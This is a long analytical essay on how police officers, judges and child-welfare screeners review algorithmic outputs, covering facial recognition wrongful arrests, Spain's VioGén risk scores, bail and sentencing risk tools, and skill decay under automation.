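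The objection assumes that the software's accuracy in a test carries over to the image on the operator's screen. Carragher and Hancock used fairly good photographs of people facing the camera, but investigators often have a grainy frame taken from above, with half the face in shadow. In Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University points out that nobody has independently tested the software's accuracy as police typically use it, on such images and with an officer choosing from a list. An operator can't sensibly defer to an accuracy rate that nobody has measured. Operators are also most tempted to defer when the image is poor, because they are then least certain of their own judgement.

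An operator can also infer very little from a good test result about searches in which the offender isn't in the database. Suppose that the offender is there in a share *p* of searches and that the software ranks him first in 99% of those. An operator who always accepts the top face is then right in 0.99*p* of all searches. About 11% of the people the operator names are innocent if *p* is 90%, and about half are if *p* is 50%. The software's 99% is the same in both cases, so the operator can't use it to tell them apart. A minimum score would remove some of the innocent people, but not those who resemble the offender closely enough to pass it.

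An average error rate can also hide errors that fall repeatedly on the same people. Research for the Home Office found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*. An operator who trusts the tool equally on every face will pass on far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white faces.

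The man in that headline is Alvi Choudhury, whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles from his home. Thames Valley Police defended the arrest by saying officers had visually assessed the software's match. Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. If his description is fair, officers accepted a match they should have rejected easily. A single case can't show whether they deferred to the software or were bad at comparing faces.

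His photograph was in the database because police had mistakenly arrested him once before, in 2021. He now worries that the software will match him to other crimes. His worry is reasonable, because his face will resemble the same strangers in the next search, and a reviewer who defers to the software will repeat the error.

### What an alert does to an officer's suspicion

A live alert may shape what an officer expects before they speak to the person, even though that conversation should make it easier to reject the software's answer. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* reports a 2021 argument by the sociologists Pete Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes that facial recognition changes where police suspicion comes from. They wrote that the technology "performs a framing and priming role in how suspicion is generated". After an alert, the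 officer interprets and acts on the software's suggestion, rather than starting from their own observation as a constable who recognises a wanted man would.

An officer who already thinks a man is wanted may take his reluctance to answer as evasion. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment shows how this might work, because an alert, like the background details in the experiment, comes with a suggestion of guilt. The alert may create more suspicion than it justifies. Senior officers from London and South Wales confirmed to a House of Lords committee in 2023 that they choose watchlist images by general categories of crime, without assessing the threat each person poses.

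The "presumption to intervene" that Fussey and Murray saw in London's early trials fits this account, but it had limits, since officers in those trials also rejected 16 of 42 alerts at the screen. The researchers observed officers without a comparison group who met the same people without an alert, so it is hard to say how much of the suspicion came from the software. They also didn't follow the same officers for years, so they couldn't show whether the effect grows or fades.

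Officers can still misidentify someone they meet in person. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs. A person's name, documents and answers are more useful than a second look at the face, provided the officer gives them enough weight. The officers who stopped Thompson in London apparently did not.

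Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued in 2025 that a facial recognition alert alone doesn't give British police the reasonable suspicion they need to detain someone, so the person is entitled to decline to answer questions. An officer who assumes the match is correct may not recognize that right.

### The arrest of Jalil Richardson

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park. He discovered that it was stolen and reported it to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. Investigators ran the seller's face from surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match", according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*.

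Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles away. His time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. The investigators' next known step was to put together a photo line-up and show it to the witness and the witness's brother.

Police then arrested Richardson in North Carolina. He spent 33 days in jail there and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. He complains in Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that nobody contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida, and that the officer handling the search result "just automatically put a warrant out for my arrest".

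The "85 percent" is a similarity score, not the probability that Richardson was the seller, although it sounds like one. The sheriff's office has access to a database with about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving-licence photographs. If only one stranger in a million would score 85 or more against a particular image, and the photographs all showed different people, about 40 strangers would reach that score. Even if the offender were also in the database, someone about whom police knew only that score would have about one chance in 41 of being the offender.

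The sheriff's office replied that its detectives use all available resources and that "it is incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor" in the arrest. Sheriff T.K. Waters had said of an earlier case that if an officer offered him a facial recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". But Reason could identify only one other investigative step, the line-up, so the office's defence depends on whether the line-up was independent evidence.

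### How a photo line-up repeats the software's mistake

A photo line-up mixes the suspect's picture with pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. If the police suspect the wrong man for a reason unrelated to his appearance, such as a mistaken tip about his car, he should look no more like the offender than the fillers do. A witness who guesses among six pictures will then choose him only one time in six, so a witness's choice of the suspect is some evidence that he is the offender.

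Facial recognition removes this protection, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explains in a lawsuit over another Jacksonville case. The software selects the innocent man because he resembles the offender. Police then choose fillers who resemble that man, so the fillers will usually look less like the offender than he does. A witness with a good memory will look for the face closest to the offender's, which belongs to the man the software selected. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies mistaken identifications, also warns that witnesses shown such pictures are very likely to identify someone, even if they are wrong.

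A hypothetical example shows how much weaker the evidence becomes. Suppose witnesses pick the suspect 80% of the time when he is guilty. If he is innocent and looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, they pick him one time in six, so an identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 4.8 (80% divided by one sixth). If he is innocent but was the software's closest lookalike, witnesses might pick him 70% of the time, and an identification would multiply the odds by only 1.14 (80% divided by 70%).

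A second witness makes the mistake look even more convincing. An investigator who starts with even odds and believes each identification multiplies them by 4.8 will be 96% sure after two. With the lookalike, the correct figure is 57%. Both witnesses noticed the same resemblance the software found, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the match itself.

This kind of line-up therefore doesn't count as corroboration. The time cards were independent evidence because they don't depend on how Richardson's face looks. A phone record or a fingerprint in the car would also have been independent.

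### Other wrongful arrests and the police replies

The lawsuit that describes the line-up problem concerns Robert Dillon. Police in Jacksonville Beach arrested him in 2024 over the attempted abduction of a child, although he lived 300 miles away. An investigator from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had run the facial recognition search. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which maintains the database, responded to the suit by saying that facial recognition results are never "matches", that officers must investigate independently, and that failures to do so are "a people problem".

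In another Jacksonville case that Biometric Update describes, the face comparison may have been correct. A sex offender who thought he was writing to a 13-year-old girl sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. Police searched for the face, got a candidate and arrested the man in the pictures. Even an ideal reviewer would have accepted the match, because it was the right face, so only an investigation into who had sent the photographs could have protected him.

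An identification made by software can also be passed on without any mention of the software. Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she said she had never visited before her arrest. A bank investigator had told police in Montgomery County that somebody using facial recognition software had suggested her name. When the investigator wrote to two neighbouring counties, he said only that the woman in their footage "was recognized" from the Montgomery case, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*.

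Officers in all three counties compared photographs of Williams with the bank's pictures and charged her. Two of the forces also cited her old convictions for cheque fraud, the kind of detail that swayed people in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. The officers in the neighbouring counties could hardly have allowed for automation bias if they didn't know a machine was involved. Anne Arundel County's police replied that they independently investigate and corroborate all tips, and that a judicial officer reviews every charge. The other two forces did not respond to questions about her case.

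An experiment suggests that an answer from a person can have much the same effect as one from a machine. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, told participants that someone with exceptional face recognition ability had already decided whether a person in a video matched a photograph. This influenced participants' answers, including those of participants who were better at recognising faces. An investigator who hears that a trained operator has confirmed a match is in a similar position.

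The case of Angela Lipps shows why it isn't enough to ask whether police did any further work. Lipps, from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to identify her as a suspect in a bank fraud. She said she had never been to North Dakota, and the charges were eventually dismissed. Fargo's police said they had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI" before seeking charges, but those steps evidently failed to establish where she had been.

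In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that it had identified 75 American police departments that used facial recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Only 23 had kept enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of those 23, in twelve states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. This count doesn't measure how often each department made such arrests, but it shows that the practice extends beyond Jacksonville.

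### What the known cases leave out

The ACLU has identified at least 15 people police have arrested since 2019 because of false matches. That total can't show how often review fails, because it leaves out the false matches that reviewers correctly rejected, which led to no arrest, lawsuit or newspaper story.

Many accepted errors probably stay hidden too. Williams didn't find out for years that facial recognition had led police to her. The people in the known cases often had unusually strong evidence of their innocence. Richardson had his time cards, and he, Dillon, Lipps, Williams and Choudhury all lived far from the crimes. Someone who lived near the crime and was alone at the time would find it much harder to show that the software was wrong, and might plead guilty to get out of jail.

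The cases also can't show whether review has worsened. The known number of wrongful arrests rose from eight when the Post published its findings to 15 in a later count, but some of that increase may be older cases coming to light. Lawyers and reporters have been searching for such cases, and old ones take a long time to surface. Williams was arrested in 2021, but the arrest didn't make the news until 2026. Even if the true number of wrongful arrests has risen, the cause could be that police run more searches while reviewers reject the same share of false matches as before. Detecting a decline would require knowing that share for the same department in two different years, and none of these cases provides it for even one.

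## How police and courts follow or ignore predictions over time

The officers behind the known wrongful arrests accepted recommendations they should have rejected, but reviewers can also ignore a tool that is right. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls the first problem misuse, which is relying on a machine more than it deserves, as when a sergeant sends every patrol where a poor forecast points. It calls the second disuse, which is neglecting a machine that would have helped, as when a sergeant ignores a good forecast.

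More recent studies suggest a third pattern, selective use, in which people follow scores that confirm what they already thought and disregard those that don't. Selective users may agree with the tool most of the time even though it never changes their minds.

Reviewers can't easily tell which of these is happening with a prediction, because the outcome comes late, if at all, and protection or patrols may have changed it. They therefore learn little about when to trust the tool, and workload, habit and fear of blame have more influence on whether they follow it.

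### How VioGén turns answers into protection

Since 2007, Spain's interior ministry has run VioGén, its system for assessing the risk that a partner or former partner will be violent again. It covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The officer who takes a woman's report asks her yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man's threats have got worse in the past six months and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The officer can also use police records, witnesses and other evidence.

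The software gives each "yes" a weight and adds the weights up. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) sets out the cut-offs for the form that police used from 2016 to 2019, and González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas (2018), in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, list what each level required of the police:

| Risk level | Total score | Typical police measures | Next assessment |
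|---|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | up to 9.353 | Advice and information about her rights | No interval listed |
| Low | up to 21.886 | Emergency numbers, occasional phone calls | Within 60 days |
| Medium | up to 34.715 | Occasional checks at her home and workplace | Within 30 days |
| High | up to 45.284 | Frequent checks, pressure to move to a refuge or a relative's home | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | above 45.284 | Permanent protection, close watch on the man | Within 72 hours |

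According to Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, the designers wanted the lowest levels to contain few women who would be attacked again. They also wanted the number of women at each level to fit the resources available to protect them. A "low" result therefore partly reflects how many officers Spain has.

Since 2019 the software has also calculated the risk of homicide separately. If that risk is high enough, the software raises a case from one of the three lower levels to medium or high without a decision by the officer.

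At the end of the assessment, the system shows the officer a summary of the answers. The officer then either agrees with the result or chooses another level and gives reasons. The ministry's manual, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), allows officers to raise the level but not lower it. The 2018 book mentions no such limit, so the rule may have changed between the two.

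A rule that lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it makes sense if missing a danger is much worse than overestimating one. But an officer who changes "medium" to "high" also gives colleagues more work, because they must then make frequent checks at the woman's home and workplace. A police union told the New York Times, for an investigation of VioGén that The Star reprinted in August 2024, that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women.

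Officers may also overrule the software without any override appearing in the records. In their book, González Álvarez and colleagues describe a check of the follow-up form, which police fill in as a case develops, that produced somewhat different levels from the original validation. They attribute the difference to the officers doing the assessments, who use the system according to their own judgement and experience. That could mean that an experienced officer who thinks a level is wrong changes the answer to a borderline question, but the remark is too vague to show whether or how often this happens.

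### One figure from 2014

Almost every account of VioGén mentions that officers accept its result about 95% of the time. González Álvarez and colleagues take this figure from a 2014 work by Zurita, as does Eticas. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* also date it to a 2014 study. The figure therefore describes how officers treated a form that the ministry replaced in 2016. The ministry has revised the system twice more since then.

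Later accounts tend to repeat the 95% acceptance figure without its date. The New York Times attributed it to officials in 2024 and then to its own investigation, in an article that The Star reprinted as *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) credits it to Eticas, which didn't measure it. There is only one known measurement, so these accounts are not evidence that acceptance stayed at 95% for more than a decade. Officials may have given the New York Times a newer count that matched the old one, but no published data support that.

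Eticas also writes in one place that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score, and in another that officers kept it in 95% of cases. The first claim would mean that a small minority of officers made all the changes. The second is correct, because the figure in the 2018 book is about how often officers agree with a result.

The 95% agreement rate shows that officers rarely used their formal power to disagree in or before 2014, but an agreement rate doesn't measure how many errors they caught. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019), a later study of the 2016 form, gives an idea of how many they could have caught. It followed 7,147 new complaints for 320 days, and police recorded further violence in 14.3% of them, or about 1,022. The form had a sensitivity of 79%, so it failed to flag roughly 215 of those cases. If officers had overridden 5% of all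 results, they would have made 357 overrides, and could have raised the risk level in all of the 215 missed cases or in none of them.

The same study suggests that attentive officers could have improved considerably on the form's scores. The form's AUC was 0.62, which means that a randomly chosen woman who suffered further violence would have a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who didn't 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The form also flagged 65% of the women for whom police recorded no further violence. Some of these were false alarms, but in other cases protection may have prevented violence, as González Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge.

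There is only indirect evidence on whether officers have come to accept more of VioGén's results over the years. Police and government officials told the New York Times that officers were sceptical of the system at first but that it soon became part of everyday work. Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create the system and works for the ministry, told ABC News in Australia in December 2025 that officers who have used it a lot tend to trust its result.

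His remark fits the theory of learned carelessness, but experienced officers may also trust the tool because they have seen it work, and officers who disliked it may have moved to other jobs. Eticas cites a claim, without figures, that officers relied on the software more when the pandemic increased their workload. The criminologist Juan José Medina told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the police or the courts.

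Even a new count of how often officers accept the tool's recommendations would be hard to compare with the old one, because the recommendations have changed. In the figures that Eticas reproduces, the share of active cases at medium risk or above rose from 5.8% in 2015 to 12.9% in 2021. The homicide calculation now raises some risk levels that an officer might once have had to raise by hand. Officers could therefore have accepted more recommendations without checking them less carefully.

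### What the homicides show

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid. An officer entered her answers into VioGén, which returned "low risk". The police accepted the result, and she went home without further protection. Her husband was released the next day and killed her seven weeks later.

Neighbours had heard Hemid's screams, but they told the New York Times that police never interviewed them. Police also hadn't interviewed staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. The officer had the power to raise the risk level but hadn't collected the information that might have justified it.

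Answers to the Viogén questionnaire are often incomplete. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that over 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire. Eticas worked with a foundation for survivors of violence, so these women may not be typical. But someone in shock can easily leave things out when talking to a police officer about the father of her children.

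The New York Times examined Spanish judicial reports that gave the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed. Of these, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. AlgorithmWatch describes an earlier leaked document that gives a low or non-specific risk level for 14 of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker.

The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. Also, most women in the system are at the bottom two risk levels, which made up 83% of active cases in 2024. If the levels were unrelated to danger, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have been at those two levels. The actual number was 55, which is considerably fewer, though the comparison is rough because the killings go back to 2010. The levels do separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, but over half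 of the women killed were among those whom police protected least.

These counts measure the tool more than the officers who review its scores. They leave out any woman who survived because an officer raised a low score. Homicide is also so rare that even a very careful officer could hardly have predicted which women would be killed. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women reported as victims since 2007 had been killed after an assessment.

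Courts also receive VioGén's result. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her, and the software rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Her family won a case against the state in 2020. Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* discusses what is presumably the same case, in which Spain's National Court ordered the interior ministry to pay compensation for an error in calculating risk.

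If an officer relies on the software and the judge relies on the risk level the officer passed on, nobody has assessed the case independently, and the judge is not the second check on the police that they should be. Not every judge relies on the risk level. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who hears such cases in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes grants an order when VioGén shows a low risk and sometimes finds no danger when it shows a high one.

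### The 2025 revision

In January 2025 the government announced VioGén 2. The software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police have to enter more information about her. Agencies are supposed to be able to share information more easily, and some women also receive personalised protection plans.

Sanz Gallardo thinks the reform lets officers use their own judgement more. The additional information about a woman's circumstances might do that, because it gives officers more to weigh against the score. But the software uses the same information, and officials expect it to make the predictions more accurate, which would leave officers even fewer errors to notice. The reform also removes the lowest label, but that doesn't help officers notice when a "low" should have been a "high".

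No figure has appeared for how often officers accept the new system's risk levels. An ABC News report of December 2025 still gave 95%, and said that 274 women had been killed after police entered them into VioGén. The ministry has rarely let academics use its data, and López-Ossorio told the BBC that an external audit could endanger the women whose cases are on file. That concern is serious for individual records, but a yearly count of how often officers raised each risk level would not identify anyone.

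### Judges who went back to their habits

The best evidence on how people use risk scores over several years comes from American courts rather than the police. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges were expected to release defendants at low or moderate risk without requiring payment, and had to give a reason if they decided otherwise.

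In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges substantially changed how they set bail, but the number of defendants released before trial rose only a little. These effects wore off as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and offences before trial also rose.

Kentucky's judges came to follow their prediction tool less over time, even though the law required them to use it and the default favoured its recommendation. Research on cockpits alone would have suggested that they would follow it more. The study does not show exactly why they followed it less. Some judges may have learned that the scores weren't much use. Others may have worried about press coverage, because a judge who releases a dangerous man can expect criticism, whereas nobody finds out that a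 man in jail would have behaved well outside.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found something similar in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a study of sentencing in Virginia. Judges there received a risk score as advice after a conviction, and a low score was meant to steer less dangerous offenders away from prison. The scores did influence judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

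In Virginia, part of the reason is clearer. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raises the score. But judges have long been lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame, and they remained lenient despite the high scores.

The judges may have agreed that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought a long sentence was unfair, so it would be odd to call this an error. A more accurate score wouldn't have changed their minds. Before calling someone's behaviour disuse, one therefore has to ask whether the tool was designed for the same goal that its user has.

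Use of the scores faded in both Kentucky and Virginia, even though the two states used them for different decisions and under different rules, so the Kentucky result is less likely to have been a local accident. Judges are unusual, however, because they have a strong tradition of independence and nobody expects them to work through a queue of alerts. A constable whose sergeant is waiting for a completed form is less able to go back to old habits.

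### Who chooses what the patrol sees

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of the introduction of crime forecasts in the Dutch police. It focuses on the intelligence officers who worked between the software and the police managers who were supposed to act on its forecasts.

At first these intelligence officers mostly passed the forecasts on. Managers wanted to know what the forecasts meant, so the officers began to interpret them. But nobody could explain how the algorithm had arrived at a particular prediction, and by the end the officers were choosing what to pass on and substituting their own judgement for the software's.

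Whether this counts as misuse or disuse depends on whose decisions one examines. The intelligence officers increasingly disregarded the algorithm, but the managers received predictions that still had the authority of a forecast while depending a good deal on a colleague's opinion. If the managers accepted all of these predictions, a survey of their decisions would have made it look as if the police followed the algorithm closely.

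An ethnography of one organisation can show that such a change happens, and this one covers a longer period than any experiment in this field. It can't show whether the intelligence officers' choices were better than the algorithm's. The officers knew the area and may have removed foolish predictions, but they may equally have put back the places where the police had always gone, a habit the forecasts were supposed to correct.

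### Following the scores that confirm a hunch

In their 2023 article *'Just like I thought'*, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether Dutch police officers follow recommendations selectively, using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether a recommendation matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with what they already believed, and explanations made no difference to their trust.

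It may be partly reasonable for officers to trust a forecast more when it matches their own view. Suppose an officer and a forecast are each right about a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The forecast is then right 84% of the time when the two agree but only half the time when they disagree, so the officer should trust it more when they agree.

But the calculation depends on officers' mistakes being independent of the software's, and in policing they often aren't, because the forecasts are based on police records. If officers have spent years looking for drugs on one estate, the records will show drugs there, the software will flag the estate, and the officers will take this as confirmation. Selective use also removes much of the reason for having the tool. An officer who ignores every forecast that surprises him will avoid some of its errors, but he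 will also ignore the forecasts that could have corrected his own.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) looked for the same pattern outside policing in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In three Dutch experiments, participants received a prediction about school teachers' performance, supposedly from an algorithm or a human expert. They didn't follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any experiment. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, regardless of its supposed source.

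The stereotype effect didn't appear in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. Shortly before it, a scandal had broken over an algorithm the Dutch tax authorities used in childcare benefits, which had led officials to treat innocent families as fraudsters. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the two groups differed in other ways. If they are right, a public failure can change how a profession treats such advice.

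### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came close to being a natural test of whether staff notice a tool's errors. The tool is used in child welfare, but the task resembles VioGén's. When someone calls a hotline to report suspected abuse, a screener decides whether to investigate, with the help of a risk score that software calculates from public records. For a time, the fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores, and the screeners didn't know.

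*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation.

The screeners didn't need to understand the algorithm to do this, because they could compare its score with the caller's account and with the family's records, which they could look at themselves. They also hadn't stopped using the tool, since their decisions had changed after its introduction. They generally followed it but resisted it more when it was wrong, as effective authority requires.

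The result is an average, so screeners may still have missed some faulty scores. The tool was also fairly new, so the study doesn't show how the same people would have done after five or ten years. The errors studied were failures to calculate the intended score. Screeners could have more trouble with a score that is calculated correctly but is misleading because the records leave something out, as happened with the interview in Hemid's case.

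### Why use rises in one place and fades in another

Police and judges may follow a tool more or less over time, and how long they have used it doesn't explain which happens. How much work or risk they take on by following or overriding the tool probably matters a great deal. A Spanish officer who raises a low score has to write a justification and find colleagues to do the extra checks, while accepting the score completes the form. In Kentucky, following the tool was often the riskier choice for the judge, because it meant releasing someone.

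Fear of blame could lead Spanish officers to raise VioGén scores they doubt, but it is unclear whether they expect to be blamed when the system fails. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European report on VioGén, told the New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police". Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, said in the same article that when such a system fails, people call it a human error.

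Reviewers also need independent information to check the score against. Allegheny's screeners had the call and the records, whereas Hemid's officer had a short interview with an exhausted woman. People can use such information to defend a prejudice, so having it doesn't guarantee that they will use a tool well. Without it, however, they can only accept the score or rely on instinct, and the Dutch intelligence officers ended up relying on instinct. People also tend to disregard a tool when its purpose conflicts with their own, however good their information is, as happened with young defendants in Virginia.

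These explanations come from comparing different professions in different countries, so any of them may matter less than it seems. A proper test would vary how burdensome overrides are within one police force and then follow the officers for several years.

Officers' use of predictions can also change suddenly. In the Berlin experiments on automated aids, a noticed failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct answers did, and officers are likely to notice a failure when a killing makes the national news. In the summer of 2024, former partners killed three women in Spain within 24 hours. The system had rated one of the women's risk as "low", but the interior minister responded that he had "absolute confidence" in it. Officers who read about her death may have felt less confident in the system and raised more risk levels in the following weeks. But unless they also learned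 what the first assessment had missed, they would have overridden more scores without getting better at telling which ones were wrong.

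## How skills, time and checks are lost over the years

Recognizing a wrong score takes skill, and people lose skills they don't use. This loss, called skill decay, differs from complacency because a reviewer whose skill has decayed may check every recommendation carefully and still miss the errors. It is also slow, so unlike a brief spell of boredom, it could make a reviewer worse from one year to the next.

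### Why supervising a machine takes practice at the job

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need to supervise it. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they still leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person has to be able to do the job by hand but no longer gets to practise it. After some years of watching a plant run itself, a once expert operator is close to being a beginner again, and the job is harder than usual when something has gone wrong.

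The argument applies to knowledge as well as manual skills. People recall most easily what they use often, and operators learn how a process behaves by changing something and seeing what happens. Operators who only watch get neither kind of practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would never have done it. She also pointed out that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

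Bainbridge also argued that when a computer takes over because it decides better than people do, the supervisor can't check its decisions by making them again independently, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. The operator of a face search is in much the same position. Nobody can look through millions of facial records to see whether the software overlooked someone, so the operator judges whether the candidates look plausible, and a lookalike usually looks plausible.

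### What pilots kept and what they lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested how much airline pilots forget. They put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation each could use, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

The pilots had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. Staying involved may have kept the other pilots' knowledge fresh, or pilots who knew less may have found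 it harder to concentrate.

Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found that manual skills also suffer without recent practice. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), they had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand on basic instruments and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

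The two results are less contradictory than they look. Haslbeck and Hoermann had eight times as many pilots and a finer measure, so they could detect a loss too small to show up in Casner's grades. Neither team followed the same pilots over time, so the difference between the fleets could partly reflect who chooses long-haul flying, although the lack of landings is a more natural explanation.

Police operators also differ widely in how often they run searches. If the pilots are a guide, an operator who qualified ten years ago and runs one search a month could be worse than a colleague who qualified last year and runs ten a day. But the busy operator is getting practice in reviewing the software's suggestions, and may get none in identifying someone without them.

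### Endoscopists who had worked with AI for three months

A 2025 study is closer to police work because it concerns professionals who look for something rare in an image while software points to it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues used records from four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. After that, doctors examined patients with or without the software, depending on the date.

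The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

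If the software caused the fall, experts can get noticeably worse at unaided detection in a few months. The doctors may have come to rely on the marks on the screen to know where to look, and searched less when there were none. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of ability, and they might recover quickly.

There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused the whole fall. The study had no comparison centres without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. The centres also got much busier. They did 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and 1,382 in the three months after, including those that used it. That is a 74% increase, and busier doctors may look less carefully at each patient.

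The study's result is harder to interpret because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software's help, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. Software that marks growths ought to raise detection, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. The doctors may also have become so much worse that the software made up only part of the loss. The data can't separate these explanations, and the researchers presented deskilling as a risk and called for more research.

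### What could a police reviewer forget?

Image comparison seems the skill most likely to be lost. The chief constables' critics would probably cite Kathryn Stone, the inspector of constabulary who presented a national inspection of face searches in November 2026. She said in HMICFRS's announcement that officers "no longer need to compare images manually". She presumably meant that they no longer have to leaf through custody photographs, because she also wanted decisions to remain subject to human judgement. But leafing through photographs gave officers practice in telling strangers apart, which reviewers still have to do.

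Detectives could also forget how to trace a suspect without a facial recognition search. Forces now make fewer routine media appeals to identify people, a change the inspectorate welcomed. This protects the privacy of the people pictured, but when a case begins with a search, the detective doesn't have to find a witness or ask a local officer. Mike Neville, the former London detective, told New Statesman that AI had held back the force's officers with exceptional memories for faces. But people still made most of London's identifications without the software, so the practice had not disappeared there.

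Doubting a lead is a less visible skill. A good investigator who is given a name looks for evidence that it is wrong. With a face match, this means finding out where the person was at the time before building a case that he was at the scene. Doubting a lead is more like the pilots' navigation than their handling of the controls, and it was navigation that suffered in Casner's simulator. The parallel is only suggestive, because nobody has tested whether detectives lose this ability when software gives them their suspects.

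There is a strong argument that practice matters less in image comparison than who does the job. People differ a great deal in how well they recognise faces, and the differences seem to be largely inborn. When Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues tested twins' memory for faces in 2010, the scores of identical twins correlated at 0.70 and those of non-identical twins at 0.29. In 2019, Alice Towler and colleagues found that professional face comparison courses lasting an hour or half a day didn't make people more accurate. Australian passport staff who had done the job for decades were no better than recent recruits.

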